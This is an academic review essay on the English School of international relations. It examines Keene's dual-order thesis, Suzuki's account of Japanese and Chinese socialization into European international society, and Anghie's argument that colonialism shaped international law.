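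This account entered the English School through its historians. Armitage agrees with Keene that the counter-revolutionary picture lies behind the school's work, and credits him with refuting the myths that the states system dates from Westphalia and that Grotius was its prophet. Keene also points out that Bull reversed the order in which the ideas appeared. Bull began with a system of states and asked when it became a society, but lawyers had been writing about a society of nations for more than a century before anyone described a states system, and they did not mean a group of equal territorial states.

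The political motives of these historians do not make their picture false. Gentz wanted to defeat Napoleon, but there may really have been a states system that Napoleon destroyed. Keene must also show that the picture misdescribes the earlier period, and for Germany, at least, it does. After 1648 the German princes still belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and answered to its courts. The peace treaties also generally required each territory to keep the churches it had in 1624, whatever its prince believed. Westphalia thus protected religious toleration partly by limiting sovereignty, which fits neither the standard story nor Keene's tidy contrast between toleration at home and divided sovereignty abroad.

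Heeren also fits Keene's argument awkwardly, because his history included the colonies. Later scholars who adopted his account of the states system but left out the colonies are more to blame than he is.

### Toleration and civilization

Keene thinks the decisive change came when Europeans began to use the word "civilization" to sort peoples. They used it to decide where one kind of law stopped and another began, and what the law beyond that line was for. John Stuart Mill and others defined civilization by commerce, technology, secure property and good government. A European who took over an Indian ruler's courts could then say that he was improving them.

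Put as a chain of premises, the dual-order thesis runs as follows:

1. Within Europe, international order existed to promote toleration. States recognized one another's independence so that peoples with different beliefs and governments could live together in peace.
2. Beyond Europe, it existed to promote civilization. Europeans divided sovereignty with local rulers, and protected individual rights, in order to make other peoples more like themselves.
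3. By the mid to late nineteenth century there was a clear border between the two orders.
4. In the twentieth century they merged into a single worldwide order that kept both purposes.

The Dutch case is hard to reconcile with the claim about civilization. Dutch officials divided sovereignty on Java for well over a century before they said much about improving the Javanese. The Cultivation System existed to raise money, and in the 1850s its profits supplied roughly a third of the Dutch government's revenue. Its forced deliveries at fixed prices also fit poorly with the protection of private property, and Dutch liberals attacked the system for that reason. Queen Wilhelmina did not tell parliament until 1901 that the Netherlands had a moral duty to the people of the Indies.

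Keene can reply that he never dated the civilizing purpose to the seventeenth century. He describes it as something new that changed the use of older ideas. That is fair, but it means that the structure of colonial rule does not depend on the purpose. Divided sovereignty suited a small number of foreigners who wanted revenue and trade from a large population, and would have done so whether or not they hoped to civilize anyone. The purpose matters more for explaining how European governments justified this rule and why they kept extending it into land law, schooling and family life.

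### Did Europeans tolerate one another?

The partitions of Poland are the hardest European case for both Keene and Bull. Poland–Lithuania was a Christian state with a parliament and ambassadors, and a recognized member of European society. In 1768 Catherine II of Russia forced its parliament to grant political rights to Orthodox and Protestant minorities, and made Russia the guarantor of the Polish constitution. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria seized nearly a third of the country. After the Poles adopted a stronger constitution in 1791, Russia invaded, and by 1795 the three powers had divided what remained.

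Bull saw the partition of Poland as an example of the balance of power. Russia, Prussia and Austria took shares large enough to keep any one of them from gaining on the others, and a member of international society disappeared in the process. The methods are a problem for Keene's account. A foreign ruler had acquired a say in Poland's constitution and used it in the name of individuals' rights, and Frederick II of Prussia compared his new Polish subjects to the Iroquois. Keene assigns these habits to the world beyond Europe and thinks they entered the European system only in the twentieth century.

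The reaction to the partitions, however, supports Keene's account. Even Gentz, who admired the balance of power and worked for the Austrian government, condemned them as an abuse of it. Many European writers thought the partitions of Poland were unlawful, but few said the same of the British takeover of Mysore. A rule still holds if those who break it feel obliged to explain the breach away, and Poland suggests that independence was the accepted standard among European states even when the strong ignored it.

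The interventions after 1815 are more damaging, because governments defended them as correct. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they could act against any state that had changed its government by revolution. Britain objected to the principle. Austrian troops put down a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, a French army did the same in Spain in 1823, and Russia helped to crush the Hungarian revolt against the Habsburgs in 1849. Gentz, by then Metternich's closest adviser, was secretary of the Troppau congress. The writers who had praised the states system for protecting independence did not think that this protection extended to revolutionary governments.

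Toleration describes European practice badly before about 1850, and even after that Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866. It better describes the purpose that most lawyers ascribed to the European order in the second half of the nineteenth century. This is close to Keene's claim, since he dates the full development of the divided world to those decades. But he also writes that the two orders had evolved together since the seventeenth century, and there is little early evidence for the European one.

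### Where the border ran

In the nineteenth century, the European powers gave the Ottoman Empire the status of a member of their order but still treated it in some ways as an outsider. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, they admitted the sultan to the public law of Europe and promised to respect his independence, but their consuls continued to try foreigners in his territory. From 1881, after the Ottoman government had defaulted on its loans, representatives of European bondholders ran a separate administration in Constantinople that collected several of the empire's taxes.

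The division between the two orders was also unclear in south-eastern Europe. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the powers made their recognition of Romania and Serbia depend on equal rights for people of every religion. The same congress let Austria-Hungary occupy and govern Bosnia while the sultan remained its sovereign. The powers thus agreed to divide sovereignty within Europe at the time when Keene thinks the division between the orders was sharpest.

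Latin American governments had won recognition as independent states in the 1820s, and their leaders usually thought of themselves as belonging to European civilization. They sent ambassadors and signed treaties as other states did. But European powers sent warships when these governments fell behind on their debts, as in the blockade of Venezuela in 1902–03. Latin American states do not belong in the same category as Mysore, because no European power had taken over their courts, but they were not treated as European states either, since nobody would have blockaded Belgium over a loan.

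Keene names James Lorimer, a Scottish law professor, as an exemplary source for the distinction between civilized and uncivilized nations. But Lorimer's 1883 scheme has three categories. It gave civilized states full recognition, "barbarous" ones such as the Ottoman Empire and Persia partial recognition, and "savages" recognition only as human beings. The lawyers did rank peoples, but a ranking with a large middle category is hard to present as a border between two orders.

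Keene himself later moved away from the simple division. His study of British treaties against the slave trade found several grades of polity, and in 2014 he returned to the expansion thesis in an article for the journal Millennium. In its title, a nineteenth-century "international social space" replaces the image of a society that polities enter, which suits the critics' proposal to study stratification instead of expansion. The graded account improves on his 2002 book because it treats the Ottomans, the Romanians and the Venezuelans as middle ranks rather than exceptions. But it also makes the two purposes that gave the book its force less distinct, because a polity halfway up the scale was partly under an order of toleration and partly under an order of civilization.

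### One order or two

The same governments ran both orders, sometimes at the same meeting. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, fourteen powers, including the Ottoman Empire, settled rules for claiming territory on the African coast. They bargained as formal equals but did not invite the rulers of the land they were discussing, so if there were two orders, the members of one were making law for the other.

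Both orders also recognized an individual right to property, although European international law dealt with states. Keene quotes a lawyer who explained in 1925 that treaties between members seldom mentioned the protection of private property because every member already took it for granted. The orders differed because Europeans trusted one another's governments to uphold the right but did not trust anyone else's.

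Keene shows that equality among Europeans and domination elsewhere existed at the same time, and that many of the same people justified both. The strongest version of the postcolonial case also needs evidence that the equality depended on the domination, so that European states could not have tolerated one another without colonies, and Keene does not provide it. Establishing this would require evidence, for example, that conquests overseas repeatedly settled quarrels that would otherwise have led to war in Europe. Conquests sometimes did this, but colonial rivalry also caused European wars, as when Britain and France fought over North America and India in the 1750s. Keene's thesis is compatible with a single system whose members treated outsiders by different rules, and it is easier to defend in that form.

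### The merger

Keene argues that the usual history of the twentieth century, in which new states receive the rights of old ones, describes only half of a two-way movement. Toleration spread outwards as Europeans learned to respect the independence of Asian and African peoples, while the defence of civilization moved inwards, to Europe itself. British soldiers who fought Germany in the First World War received a medal inscribed "The Great War for Civilisation". Keene regards the struggle against Nazism as the high point of this change, because Europeans then saw other Europeans as the chief threat to civilization and were defending it against a form of the racism that had once determined who counted as civilized.

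Poland moved in both directions at once. The Allies restored its independence after the First World War and in 1919 required it to sign a treaty protecting its minorities, under the supervision of the League of Nations. Britain and France accepted no such supervision of how they treated their own minorities. The Allied leaders cited the conditions of 1878 as a precedent, which suggests that the promotion of civilization inside Europe began earlier than Keene allows.

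After 1945 a right of self-determination replaced the old test of fitness for membership, but the idea that international order should improve how people live survived in a new form. The members of the United Nations undertook to respect one another's sovereignty, and in Article 55 of the Charter they also committed themselves to economic and social progress and to human rights. Barry Buzan, in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014), similarly traces the post-war duty to provide development aid back to the colonial duty to raise "less advanced" peoples.

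These commitments conflict when a government mistreats its own people. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without authorization from the UN Security Council. Russia and China called this an assault on a sovereign state, while the governments that took part thought human rights justified it. Members of the English School would usually treat the case as a dispute between pluralists and solidarists. In Keene's account, each side defends the purpose of one of the old orders. Nineteenth-century lawyers avoided the problem by applying toleration to some peoples and civilization to others. Diplomats no longer divide the world like that, at least in public, and Keene admits he does not know how to reconcile the two aims without such a division.

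Keene argues that the order now challenging state sovereignty is "as old as the society of states itself", because colonial officials had been overriding local rulers for the sake of progress and individual rights all along. This gives solidarism a colonial history, whereas Bull had treated the solidarist parts of Grotius as a hope for the future, and many writers around 2000 thought that human rights were creating a new kind of order beyond the sovereign state.

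That is a strong argument that such interventions are not new, but a weaker one against human rights. People subject to colonial rule used the language of rights too. In 1946 India, a year before its independence, complained to the UN General Assembly about South Africa's discrimination against people of Indian descent. South Africa's white government answered that this was a domestic matter protected by its sovereignty. The colonized country sought outside scrutiny and the settler government resisted it, which is the reverse of what one would expect if human rights were only the civilizing mission under another name.

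## Suzuki on what Japan and China learned from international society

Shogo Suzuki's doctoral thesis, *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society* (2005), asked what governments outside Europe learned from the European conduct that Keene described. He argued that Japan turned to imperialism in the late nineteenth century partly because its leaders wanted it to be a full member of international society. They saw that civilized states respected one another and coerced everyone else (the two faces in the title), and they set out to do both. His article *Japan's socialization into janus-faced European International Society* (2005) makes the argument about Japan alone, and his book *Civilization and Empire* (2009) covers both countries.

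### Two lessons from one society

Socialization is the process by which newcomers adopt a group's norms. English School writers mostly assumed that it makes states more cooperative, since a state that joins international society accepts diplomacy and international law. In Bull and Watson's volume, Suganami noticed that Japan also began to coerce its neighbours, and wrote that it was applying what it had learned from the West. Gong, in his own book, attributed the coercion to selfishness mixed with a sense of mission. Suzuki complains that neither explains where these new interests came from. The English School claims to understand states through the ideas of the people who run them, and Suzuki thinks that leaving out non-European ideas weakens this claim.

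His own explanation begins from something close to Keene's dual-order thesis and has four steps:

1. Nineteenth-century international society had one set of rules for relations among civilized states and another for their relations with everyone else.
2. Japanese leaders knew about both and wanted Japan to come under the first.
3. To be accepted as civilized, a state had to behave as civilized states did, which included bringing "civilization" to backward peoples.
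4. Joining international society therefore made Japan more aggressive towards its neighbours.

In 1873 Bismarck told visiting Japanese ministers that the great powers followed international law only when it suited them. This counts against Gong's view that the Japanese naively took the standard of civilization at face value until 1895, when Russia, France and Germany made Japan hand back territory it had just won from China. A realist, who explains what states do by power and security, could say that the Japanese learned nothing more than what Bismarck told them. Suzuki answers that they also saw European states treating one another by rules that those states did not apply to Asians.

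The third step is the weakest. No lawyer's version of the standard required a state to own colonies, and nobody doubted that Switzerland, which had none, was civilized. Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan in July 1894, before Japan had defeated China or taken Taiwan. Suzuki's claim is more plausible if it is about rank, because the great powers had empires and Japan's leaders wanted Japan to join them.

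Suzuki also distinguishes degrees of learning. In what he calls strategic learning, a government uses international society's rules and makes some reforms, but keeps its own idea of what kind of state it is. In emulative learning, that idea changes, and the government's interests change too, so it copies the states it regards as successful. He classes China as a strategic learner and Japan as an emulative one. This distinction makes his argument easier to test, because a strategic learner should use European methods only when they benefit it, while an emulative learner should sometimes act like a civilized power even when this leaves it worse off.

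The best-known writer Suzuki cites for the change in Japan's idea of itself is Fukuzawa Yukichi. In 1875 Fukuzawa ranked Europe and the United States as civilized, Japan, China and Turkey as half-civilized, and Africa and Australia as savage. Ten years later he wrote that Japan should leave Asia behind and deal with China and Korea just as Westerners did. But in another 1875 essay he argued that Japan would gain nothing even if Korea submitted voluntarily, because the threat to Japan's independence came from the West. He had already accepted the European ranking and still saw no reason to expand, so the ranking alone cannot explain Japan's later expansion.

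### The expedition to Taiwan

In 1871 a storm drove a ship from the Ryukyu kingdom, an island state south of Japan, onto the coast of Taiwan, where indigenous people killed 54 of the 66 survivors. Japan claimed the victims as its subjects. In 1874 it sent about 3,600 soldiers to punish the killers, although China regarded Taiwan as its own.

If Japan was imitating Europe, we would expect its officials to have described the expedition in European terms and planned to govern and reform the people it was sent to punish. If they were acting for ordinary strategic reasons, we would expect them to have wanted the territory, or a distraction from trouble at home, regardless of what Europeans thought of them.

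The imitation is easy to see in Japan's expedition to Taiwan. In 1867, Charles LeGendre, an American consul in China, sought redress for the killing of shipwrecked Americans in Taiwan, and the US navy sent a punitive expedition. LeGendre argued that China could not claim sovereignty over the indigenous territory unless it civilized its people. The Japanese government hired him in 1872 and adopted his reasoning. It gave the office in charge of its own expedition the English name "Colonization Office", and officials drew up plans to station military colonists along Taiwan's east coast.

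LeGendre also advised the government in a memorandum that punishment should be the "ostensible object" and annexation the real one. A government that follows such advice has learned which excuses Western diplomats will accept. This is strategic learning, and it does not require the government to think of itself as a civilizer. European governments used the same excuse for the same purpose, so the cynicism is consistent with imitation, but it makes the deeper change that Suzuki has in mind hard to show.

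The historian Marlene Mayo saw the Taiwan expedition as a safety valve for samurai discontent. The government had split in 1873 over whether to send an expedition to Korea, and samurai rebelled in February 1874. Suzuki replies that some leaders wanted to send troops to Taiwan before the rebellion. That is true, but the samurai already had grievances, since in 1871 the government had abolished the domains that employed them. The British minister in Tokyo, Harry Parkes, expected unemployed samurai to follow the troops to Taiwan and settle there. He also thought the Japanese were wasting money and risking a clash with China "to gratify national conceit", which is close to Suzuki's view.

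The expedition lost more than 500 men to disease. In October China agreed to pay 500,000 taels of silver and accepted that Japan had acted to protect its own subjects, which helped Japan's claim to the Ryukyus. The troops left in December. If the government aimed to show that Japan could civilize savages, it gave up that aim quickly.

### The end of the Ryukyu kingdom

The kings of Ryukyu had sent tribute to China since the fourteenth century. From 1609 the Japanese domain of Satsuma also controlled them, but it let the tribute continue because the trade was profitable. In 1875 the new government in Tokyo ordered the king to stop sending tribute. In 1879 it sent soldiers and police to remove him, and turned the kingdom into Okinawa prefecture.

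Suzuki reads this as an attempt to meet the legal requirements of European international society, in which a state had definite borders and no subject had two overlords. Japanese officials applied this doctrine to the Ryukyus more strictly than the Europeans who taught it, who agreed to divided sovereignty in Bosnia at about the same time because it suited them.

Security concerns would also have given Japan a reason to annex the Ryukyu Kingdom. Commodore Perry had used the islands as a base before his squadron forced Japan to open its ports, and the kingdom had signed treaties with the United States, France and the Netherlands in the 1850s. Any government in Tokyo would have worried about these foreign ties. The annexation itself therefore does little to show which of the two explanations is right.

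Japan's next move is more informative. In 1880 Japan offered China the southernmost islands in return for the trading privileges that Western merchants had in China. Negotiators agreed on terms, but the Chinese government never concluded the treaty. A government that wanted the islands mainly for defence is unlikely to have offered the ones nearest Taiwan. As Suzuki would expect, Japan was willing to give up territory to benefit from the unequal treaties as the Western powers did, although the privileges were also worth money.

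### The treaty with Korea

In September 1875 Korean batteries fired on a Japanese gunboat off Ganghwa Island, near Seoul, and the Japanese destroyed a fort in return. A Japanese envoy then arrived with warships and, in February 1876, obtained a treaty that opened Korean ports and gave Japan one-sided extraterritorial jurisdiction in Korea. Western states still held the same privilege in Japan at the time.

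The form of the treaty was certainly an imitation, and Gong had already said that Japan copied it from the treaties Western states had imposed on it. But Japan could have copied the method either because of a deeper change or out of plain strategic interest. An effort to reform Korea that required more of Japan than it could expect to gain would be evidence of a deeper change, while terms that weakened Japan's rivals would be evidence of strategic interest.

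The treaty's first article declared Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. This language came from European law and fits Suzuki's view that Japan was dismantling the old tributary order. It also served Japan's interests, because an independent Korea had no obligations to China. Russia had reached the Korean border in 1860, and Japanese officials worried about who would control the peninsula. For commercial gain, Japan also went beyond the Western model and obtained duty-free trade, which was better than the low tariff Western states had forced on Japan itself.

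Some Japanese later did try to reform Korea. A student of Fukuzawa's helped start a newspaper there, and Korean reformers who admired Japan attempted a coup in 1884 with the Japanese minister's support. But a reformed Korea would probably have been friendly to Japan, so these efforts do not prove that Japan cared about reform for its own sake.

China's conduct in Korea is a greater difficulty for Suzuki. After a mutiny in Seoul in 1882, the Chinese government sent troops and made a trade agreement that gave its own consular officials authority over Chinese residents. From 1885 its representative there, Yuan Shikai, interfered constantly in Korean politics. These new methods resembled those of European empires much more than those of the old tributary relationship. On Suzuki's account, China had not adopted the identity of a civilized European power. It still behaved much as Japan did, so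 a government could evidently learn to act coercively without emulative learning.

### What China chose not to learn

Chinese officials learned a good deal. In 1864 they used a newly translated American textbook of international law to make a Prussian warship release Danish ships it had seized in Chinese waters. The dockyard at Fuzhou had built fifteen ships by 1874. After the Japanese expedition, China sent soldiers and settlers into the indigenous parts of Taiwan, the kind of evidence of control that LeGendre had said was missing. The court made no comparable effort to remake its government on a European model.

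Suzuki explains the difference mainly by how each elite saw its own country. Chinese officials thought China was already the most civilized state in the world, so they did not much mind that Europeans called it half-civilized. They wanted better weapons to keep the Europeans out. Many Japanese leaders found the same label humiliating and tried to escape it.

Knüsel, a historian who reviewed the 2009 book, lists Suzuki's other explanations: Chinese hostility to European political models, Confucian ideology, the system of local government, and the court politics of the empress dowager Cixi. Japan was also smaller and easier to reform. Any of these could have slowed China even if its officials had wanted European approval, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of identity.

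Japan also had a simpler reason to value the European ranking. China stood at the top of the East Asian order, at least in theory, and had a position to lose by leaving it. Japan could rise above China only by a different measure. Knüsel notes that Suzuki recognizes this motive. The motive makes even Japan's change of identity look partly strategic.

### Whether Japan would have expanded anyway

Realists have their own theory of socialization. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the 1970s, held that states under anarchy copy whatever works for the strongest states, because those that don't may not survive. On this theory, Japan could have copied European empires for the same reason it copied European rifles. Suzuki objects that anarchy is constant and so cannot explain why Japan and China, which had seldom fought each other, became enemies in the late nineteenth century. He also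 objects that Waltz's theory allows states to learn new means but never new aims.

These are good objections to Waltz, but they do not rule out security as a motive. Japan's circumstances had changed as well as its idea of itself. Steam warships had brought Western navies to its coast, Russia had moved south, and China had lost two wars to Europeans. Yoshida Shōin, a samurai teacher whose pupils later helped to lead the new government, wrote in the 1850s that Japan should make Korea pay tribute and take Manchuria and Taiwan. He wanted Japan to be strong enough to resist the West, and he wrote this well before Japanese leaders tried to qualify as civilized.

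Yoshida's demand for tribute also supports the objection that East Asia had its own hierarchies. Japan had invaded Korea in the 1590s without any European example. Knüsel reports Suzuki's own finding that China and Japan ran competing tribute systems, and Suzuki has written elsewhere about a Japanese world order with Europe at its periphery. Chinese officials had also long divided Taiwan's indigenous people into "raw" and "cooked", according to how far they had accepted Chinese rule and customs.

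The older hierarchies do not explain the form of Japanese expansion. A tributary king usually kept his throne and governed as he liked, as long as he observed the rituals. But the Japanese government removed the king of Ryukyu, proposed to civilize the people of Taiwan, and declared Korea sovereign to separate it from China. Suzuki's evidence is strong on this point. It is much weaker on whether Japan would have expanded without the European example, and he claims only that socialization contributed to Japanese imperialism.

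An 1884 memorandum by the diplomat Hanabusa Yoshimoto combines the two motives. France was at war with China, and Hanabusa wanted Japan to occupy Taiwan before the French did. He also asked whether "the most civilised Asians" should join the Europeans in developing barbarous lands. His immediate concern was strategic, but Suzuki argues that Japan first had to choose between resisting the West as part of Asia and joining it in dealing with the rest of Asia. Fear of the West did not settle that choice, since some Japanese founded a society in 1880 to promote cooperation with China and Korea against the Western powers.

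The existence of an alternative also bears on who was responsible for the war Japan and China fought over Korea in 1894–95. Suzuki calls it an "unfortunate by-product" of the expansion of European international society. Knüsel objects that this plays down the Chinese and Japanese governments' own decisions, which is odd for a book meant to restore their role in this history.

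## Anghie on the colonial origins of international law

Suzuki's Japanese officials learned international law that Europeans had already written. Antony Anghie, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore and the University of Utah, argues that Europeans wrote much of it while deciding what they could lawfully do to peoples they considered uncivilized. Keene described two orders with different rules, but Anghie goes further, arguing that colonial problems shaped sovereignty, the central concept of the European order.

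Anghie came to the subject through Nauru, a small island in the central Pacific. In 1986 its government set up an inquiry into decades of phosphate mining under Australian administration, and he worked for it as a research assistant. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), he recalls being disturbed to find so many legal obstacles to any claim for colonial reparations. Nauru had become a sovereign state in 1968, but its sovereignty seemed to carry disadvantages that Australia's did not.

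### Third World Approaches to International Law

Anghie belongs to a movement called Third World Approaches to International Law, or TWAIL, whose members study how colonialism shaped the law and whom the law serves now. The movement dates from a 1997 conference at Harvard, and Becker Lorca (2023), in an afterword to an essay by Anghie, counts it among the dominant approaches to the subject. Its members keep the term "Third World", which many people consider outdated, partly to recall the newly independent states that met at Bandung in Indonesia in 1955 and wanted to stay out of both Cold War camps. Anghie, Chimni and colleagues write in the introduction to their *Research Handbook on Third World Approaches to International Law* (2025) that they see the Third World as a project people from anywhere can join.

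Anghie and the Indian scholar B. S. Chimni call the work of the independence era's lawyers TWAIL I and the scholarship that builds on it TWAIL II, as Critical Legal Thinking's *TWAIL Coordinates* (2019) explains. Many of the earlier lawyers searched African and Asian traditions for principles such as the binding force of treaties, to show that Europeans had not invented them. Many also attacked particular rules that protected colonial interests, such as those on nationalizing foreign property. They expected to remove the colonial parts of the law and keep the rest. Anghie doubts that this is possible if colonialism shaped the law's foundations.

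### Anghie's thesis

Textbooks of international law often begin with the puzzle of how law can exist among sovereign states when no authority stands above them. Bull started from much the same puzzle. Anghie replies that it arises only among states that already count as sovereign, and that it comes from Europe's particular history. In the colonies, a sovereign European state faced a society that lawyers had declared not sovereign, or only partly so, and the lawyers had to explain why.

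Anghie argues that "colonialism was central to the constitution of international law". He means that lawyers developed many of its basic doctrines, above all sovereignty, while trying to account for relations between Europeans and non-Europeans. He rejects the conventional view that lawyers had already completed these doctrines in Europe before governments withheld or misapplied them in the colonies.

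Anghie calls the recurring pattern the dynamic of difference. Lawyers posit a gap between a civilized culture, whose standards they treat as universal, and an uncivilized one, whose customs they treat as merely local. They then devise legal techniques to close the gap by making the uncivilized people more like the civilized. Anghie describes the process as endless because each attempt to close the gap reveals another way in which the other people fall short.

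People who discuss Anghie's thesis often conflate three claims: that colonialism influenced international law, that it was necessary to the law's core concepts, and that lawyers and officials still reproduce the colonial relation today. The first is true if lawyers took some of their arguments from colonial disputes. The second is true only if Europeans could not have arrived at sovereignty without colonialism. Each claim needs its own evidence, because whether lawyers first used a concept against colonized peoples does not determine whether it harms them now.

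### Vitoria on the Indians

Anghie begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who taught theology at Salamanca. In 1539, seven years after Francisco Pizarro's men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, Vitoria lectured on whether Spain had any right to rule the peoples of the Americas. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The Indians have the use of reason, as their cities, marriages, magistrates, laws and trade show. They therefore owned their land and had lawful rulers before any Spaniard arrived.
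2. Spain cannot base its rule on a grant from the emperor or the pope, since neither is lord of the whole world. Nor can it rely on discovery, because the land already had owners, or on the Indians' refusal to become Christians.
3. Natural law, which everyone can know by reason, allows all people to travel to other countries, stay there and trade, provided they do no harm. Christians may also preach.
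4. If the Indians prevent this, they wrong the Spaniards, and a wrong is the only just cause of war. The Spaniards must try persuasion first. If it fails, they may build forts, fight, and eventually seize cities and replace rulers.

Vitoria thus starts by conceding that the Indians own their country and ends by setting out when Spain may conquer it. Anghie finds the dynamic of difference in the middle of the argument. Because the Indians can reason, natural law binds them, and they can therefore break it. The supposedly universal rules match what Spanish merchants and missionaries wanted to do, so Indians who keep to their own customs and turn strangers away will eventually break them.

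According to Chiam's (2006) review of his book, Anghie also argues that, for Vitoria, only sovereigns could wage war and only Christians could wage a just war, so the Indians could never be fully sovereign. Vitoria's text is less one-sided. He allowed that Indians might resist armed strangers out of understandable fear. In that case they were innocent, and the Spaniards could defend themselves but could not plunder or enslave them. He also said that Spanish princes must not stop trade with the Indians. Craven (2012), in *Colonialism and Domination*, doubts that Vitoria expected Indians to use such rights themselves. The right to preach was certainly one-sided, since a Muslim could not have relied on it to preach in Seville.

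Vitoria's defenders say he was trying to restrain his countrymen. Valenzuela-Vermehren, in *Imperio, soberanía y justicia en el pensamiento internacionalista de Francisco de Vitoria*, reads the lecture as a general account of international order that limits state power and war. Vitoria disliked much of what Spaniards were doing. In 1534 he wrote that the news from Peru made his blood freeze, and in 1539 the emperor Charles V ordered the friars of Salamanca to stop discussing the subject. Anghie accepts that Vitoria was a brave champion of the Indians in his day, but thinks this makes the lecture a more insidious justification of conquest, because Vitoria put it in the language of equality.

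Near the end of the lecture, Vitoria also considered the argument that Spain might govern the Indians for their own good if they really were incapable of running a state. He neither affirmed it nor rejected it outright, but he insisted that such a government would have to serve the Indians' interests and not merely Spanish profit.

### The charge of anachronism

The Australian historian Ian Hunter rejects Anghie's way of reading these texts. In *Global justice and regional metaphysics* (2010), he argues that anyone who condemns early modern natural law as Eurocentric must assume that a non-Eurocentric idea of justice was available at the time and that the lawyers were at fault for ignoring it. In *Genealogy of a Battlefront* (2022), a history of the dispute, Wheatley reports that Hunter also argues that the ideal of global justice by which critics judge Vitoria is itself a product of European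 philosophy.

Hunter's objection is weak in this case, because people trained in the same tradition as Vitoria criticized him on the same ground without relying on a twentieth-century idea of justice. Melchor Cano, who succeeded Vitoria in his chair at Salamanca, remarked in the 1540s that the Spaniards had gone to America as conquerors and that nobody would call Alexander the Great a traveller. In 1672 the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf rejected the idea that strangers may enter a country regardless of their numbers and purpose. Hunter is more convincing about the two centuries after Vitoria. He argues that writers then used natural law mainly to build states and conduct diplomacy inside Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that colonialism gave natural law its purpose.

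Anne Orford defends Anghie on grounds of legal method. Contextualist historians, many of whom follow Quentin Skinner of Cambridge, interpret a text by asking what its author could have meant in the debates of the time, and they regard anachronism as a serious error. Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History?*, answers that lawyers cannot work this way because the past is a source of present obligations in law. A judge, for example, reads an old case to find out what people must do now.

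Orford also thinks Anghie's critics have overlooked the context he chose. Anghie opens his discussion with James Brown Scott, an adviser to the US State Department who helped found the American Society of International Law in 1906. Scott published Vitoria's lectures in English translation in 1917, in a series of legal classics paid for by Andrew Carnegie's fortune, and in 1934 he published a book presenting Vitoria as the founder of international law. He admired Vitoria's support for free trade and for educating "children of nature". A painter who could find no portrait of Vitoria for a mural at the Department of Justice in Washington painted the friar with Scott's head and hands. Orford reads Anghie as writing about this American Vitoria, whose ideas suited a century of free trade and informal empire.

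That explains well why Vitoria became famous, but it is a different claim from the one about colonial origins. Scott thought that Vitoria had anticipated the League of Nations mandates, and added that people in 1919 had believed the idea was new. If so, the League's founders did not get it from Vitoria, and Scott identified him as a precursor afterwards.

The Finnish legal historian Martti Koskenniemi sides with Orford. In *Vitoria and Us* (2014), he points out that a historian has to decide which context matters. Vitoria taught young clerics how to hear confessions, lived through a revolt in Castile, and watched American silver change Spanish commerce, and a historian can't determine from the sources which of these to put first. Koskenniemi is right, but he also wrote that the validity of such histories lies in what they contribute to emancipation today. Andrew Fitzmaurice, whose reply Wheatley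 quotes, asked who would judge which causes were emancipatory, since reactionaries have always had their own versions of history.

Fitzmaurice also said that the lawyers had misunderstood Skinner, who objects to seeing the past in terms of the present, not to learning from the past. Lauren Benton, another historian, added that many of her colleagues now study what people did, including in riots and rebellions, rather than concentrating on famous texts.

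Wheatley is puzzled that Orford defends anachronism. If imperial inequalities have survived, they are facts about the present, and scholars can examine them without treating five centuries as a single period. This is the most sensible position in the dispute, and it means that judging Vitoria cannot show whether today's law is colonial.

### How "society" replaced natural law

By the late nineteenth century, most European lawyers had replaced natural law with positivism, which bases law on the consent of states, and they needed a new test of legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under the law. Vitoria had included the Indians because they could reason. Sovereignty was the obvious test to replace reason, but it included more rulers than the lawyers wanted. The emperor of China and the king of Siam governed large territories and answered to no superior, which made them sovereign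 by the standard applied to European rulers.

According to Anghie, positivists such as John Westlake and Thomas Lawrence in England used the idea of society to get around the difficulty. They held that international law exists only among states with enough in common to form a society. A ruler outside that society might be supreme in his own country, but he could not claim rights under its law. Existing members decided who belonged by granting or withholding recognition, and they judged candidates by their civilization. Bull later used "society" to explain how states keep order among themselves, but the positivists also used it to decide who could not demand the protection of that order.

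Westlake based his test of civilization on the needs of Europeans. He asked whether a government could protect those who came to live among its people, so that they could carry on the complex life they were used to at home. An African kingdom with courts, taxes and an army could fail this test, even if its own subjects had no complaint.

Treaties were a problem for the theory, because a ruler without legal personality has no sovereignty to give away. Yet in the 1880s, agents of European governments and companies collected hundreds of agreements in which African rulers gave up territory, and governments used them as evidence against their rivals. Some lawyers said that the treaties proved only the rulers' consent, and that the legal title came from occupation. In practice, governments accepted a chief's authority to sign away his country but denied that he had any standing to complain about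 it afterwards.

Anghie has much better evidence here than in Vitoria's case. Craven notes that Westlake and other members of the Institut de Droit International, a newly founded association of lawyers, debated the terms on which Europeans could bring African territory under their rule. They were knowingly making doctrine for a colonial purpose. But governments had already argued about recognition when the United States broke away from Britain and when Spain's American colonies declared independence. These new states had been colonies, but people of European descent mostly led them, and the dispute was about when a successful rebellion creates a state. Cultural difference therefore cannot explain the whole doctrine of recognition, even in its nineteenth-century form.

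### Nauru and the League mandates

After the First World War, the victors placed Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire under mandates. A mandatory power governed each territory on behalf of the League of Nations and reported every year to a commission in Geneva. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and gave their "tutelage" to advanced nations as a sacred trust. The territories fell into three classes. The former Ottoman lands could expect independence soonest. A mandatory power could govern territories in the lowest class, such as Nauru, as part of its own territory.

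Positivists had used the idea of civilization mainly to exclude peoples, but Anghie argues that League officials set out to civilize them. In Chiam's account of this argument, the officials turned the formal criteria of statehood, such as having a government and a population, into projects for the mandatory powers to carry out. They gathered figures on health, mortality and economic growth, and reformed native political institutions. They also wrote less about "uncivilized" peoples and more about economically "backward" ones. The division between peoples remained, but it now looked like a technical matter for economists and administrators. Anghie traces the methods of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to this change.

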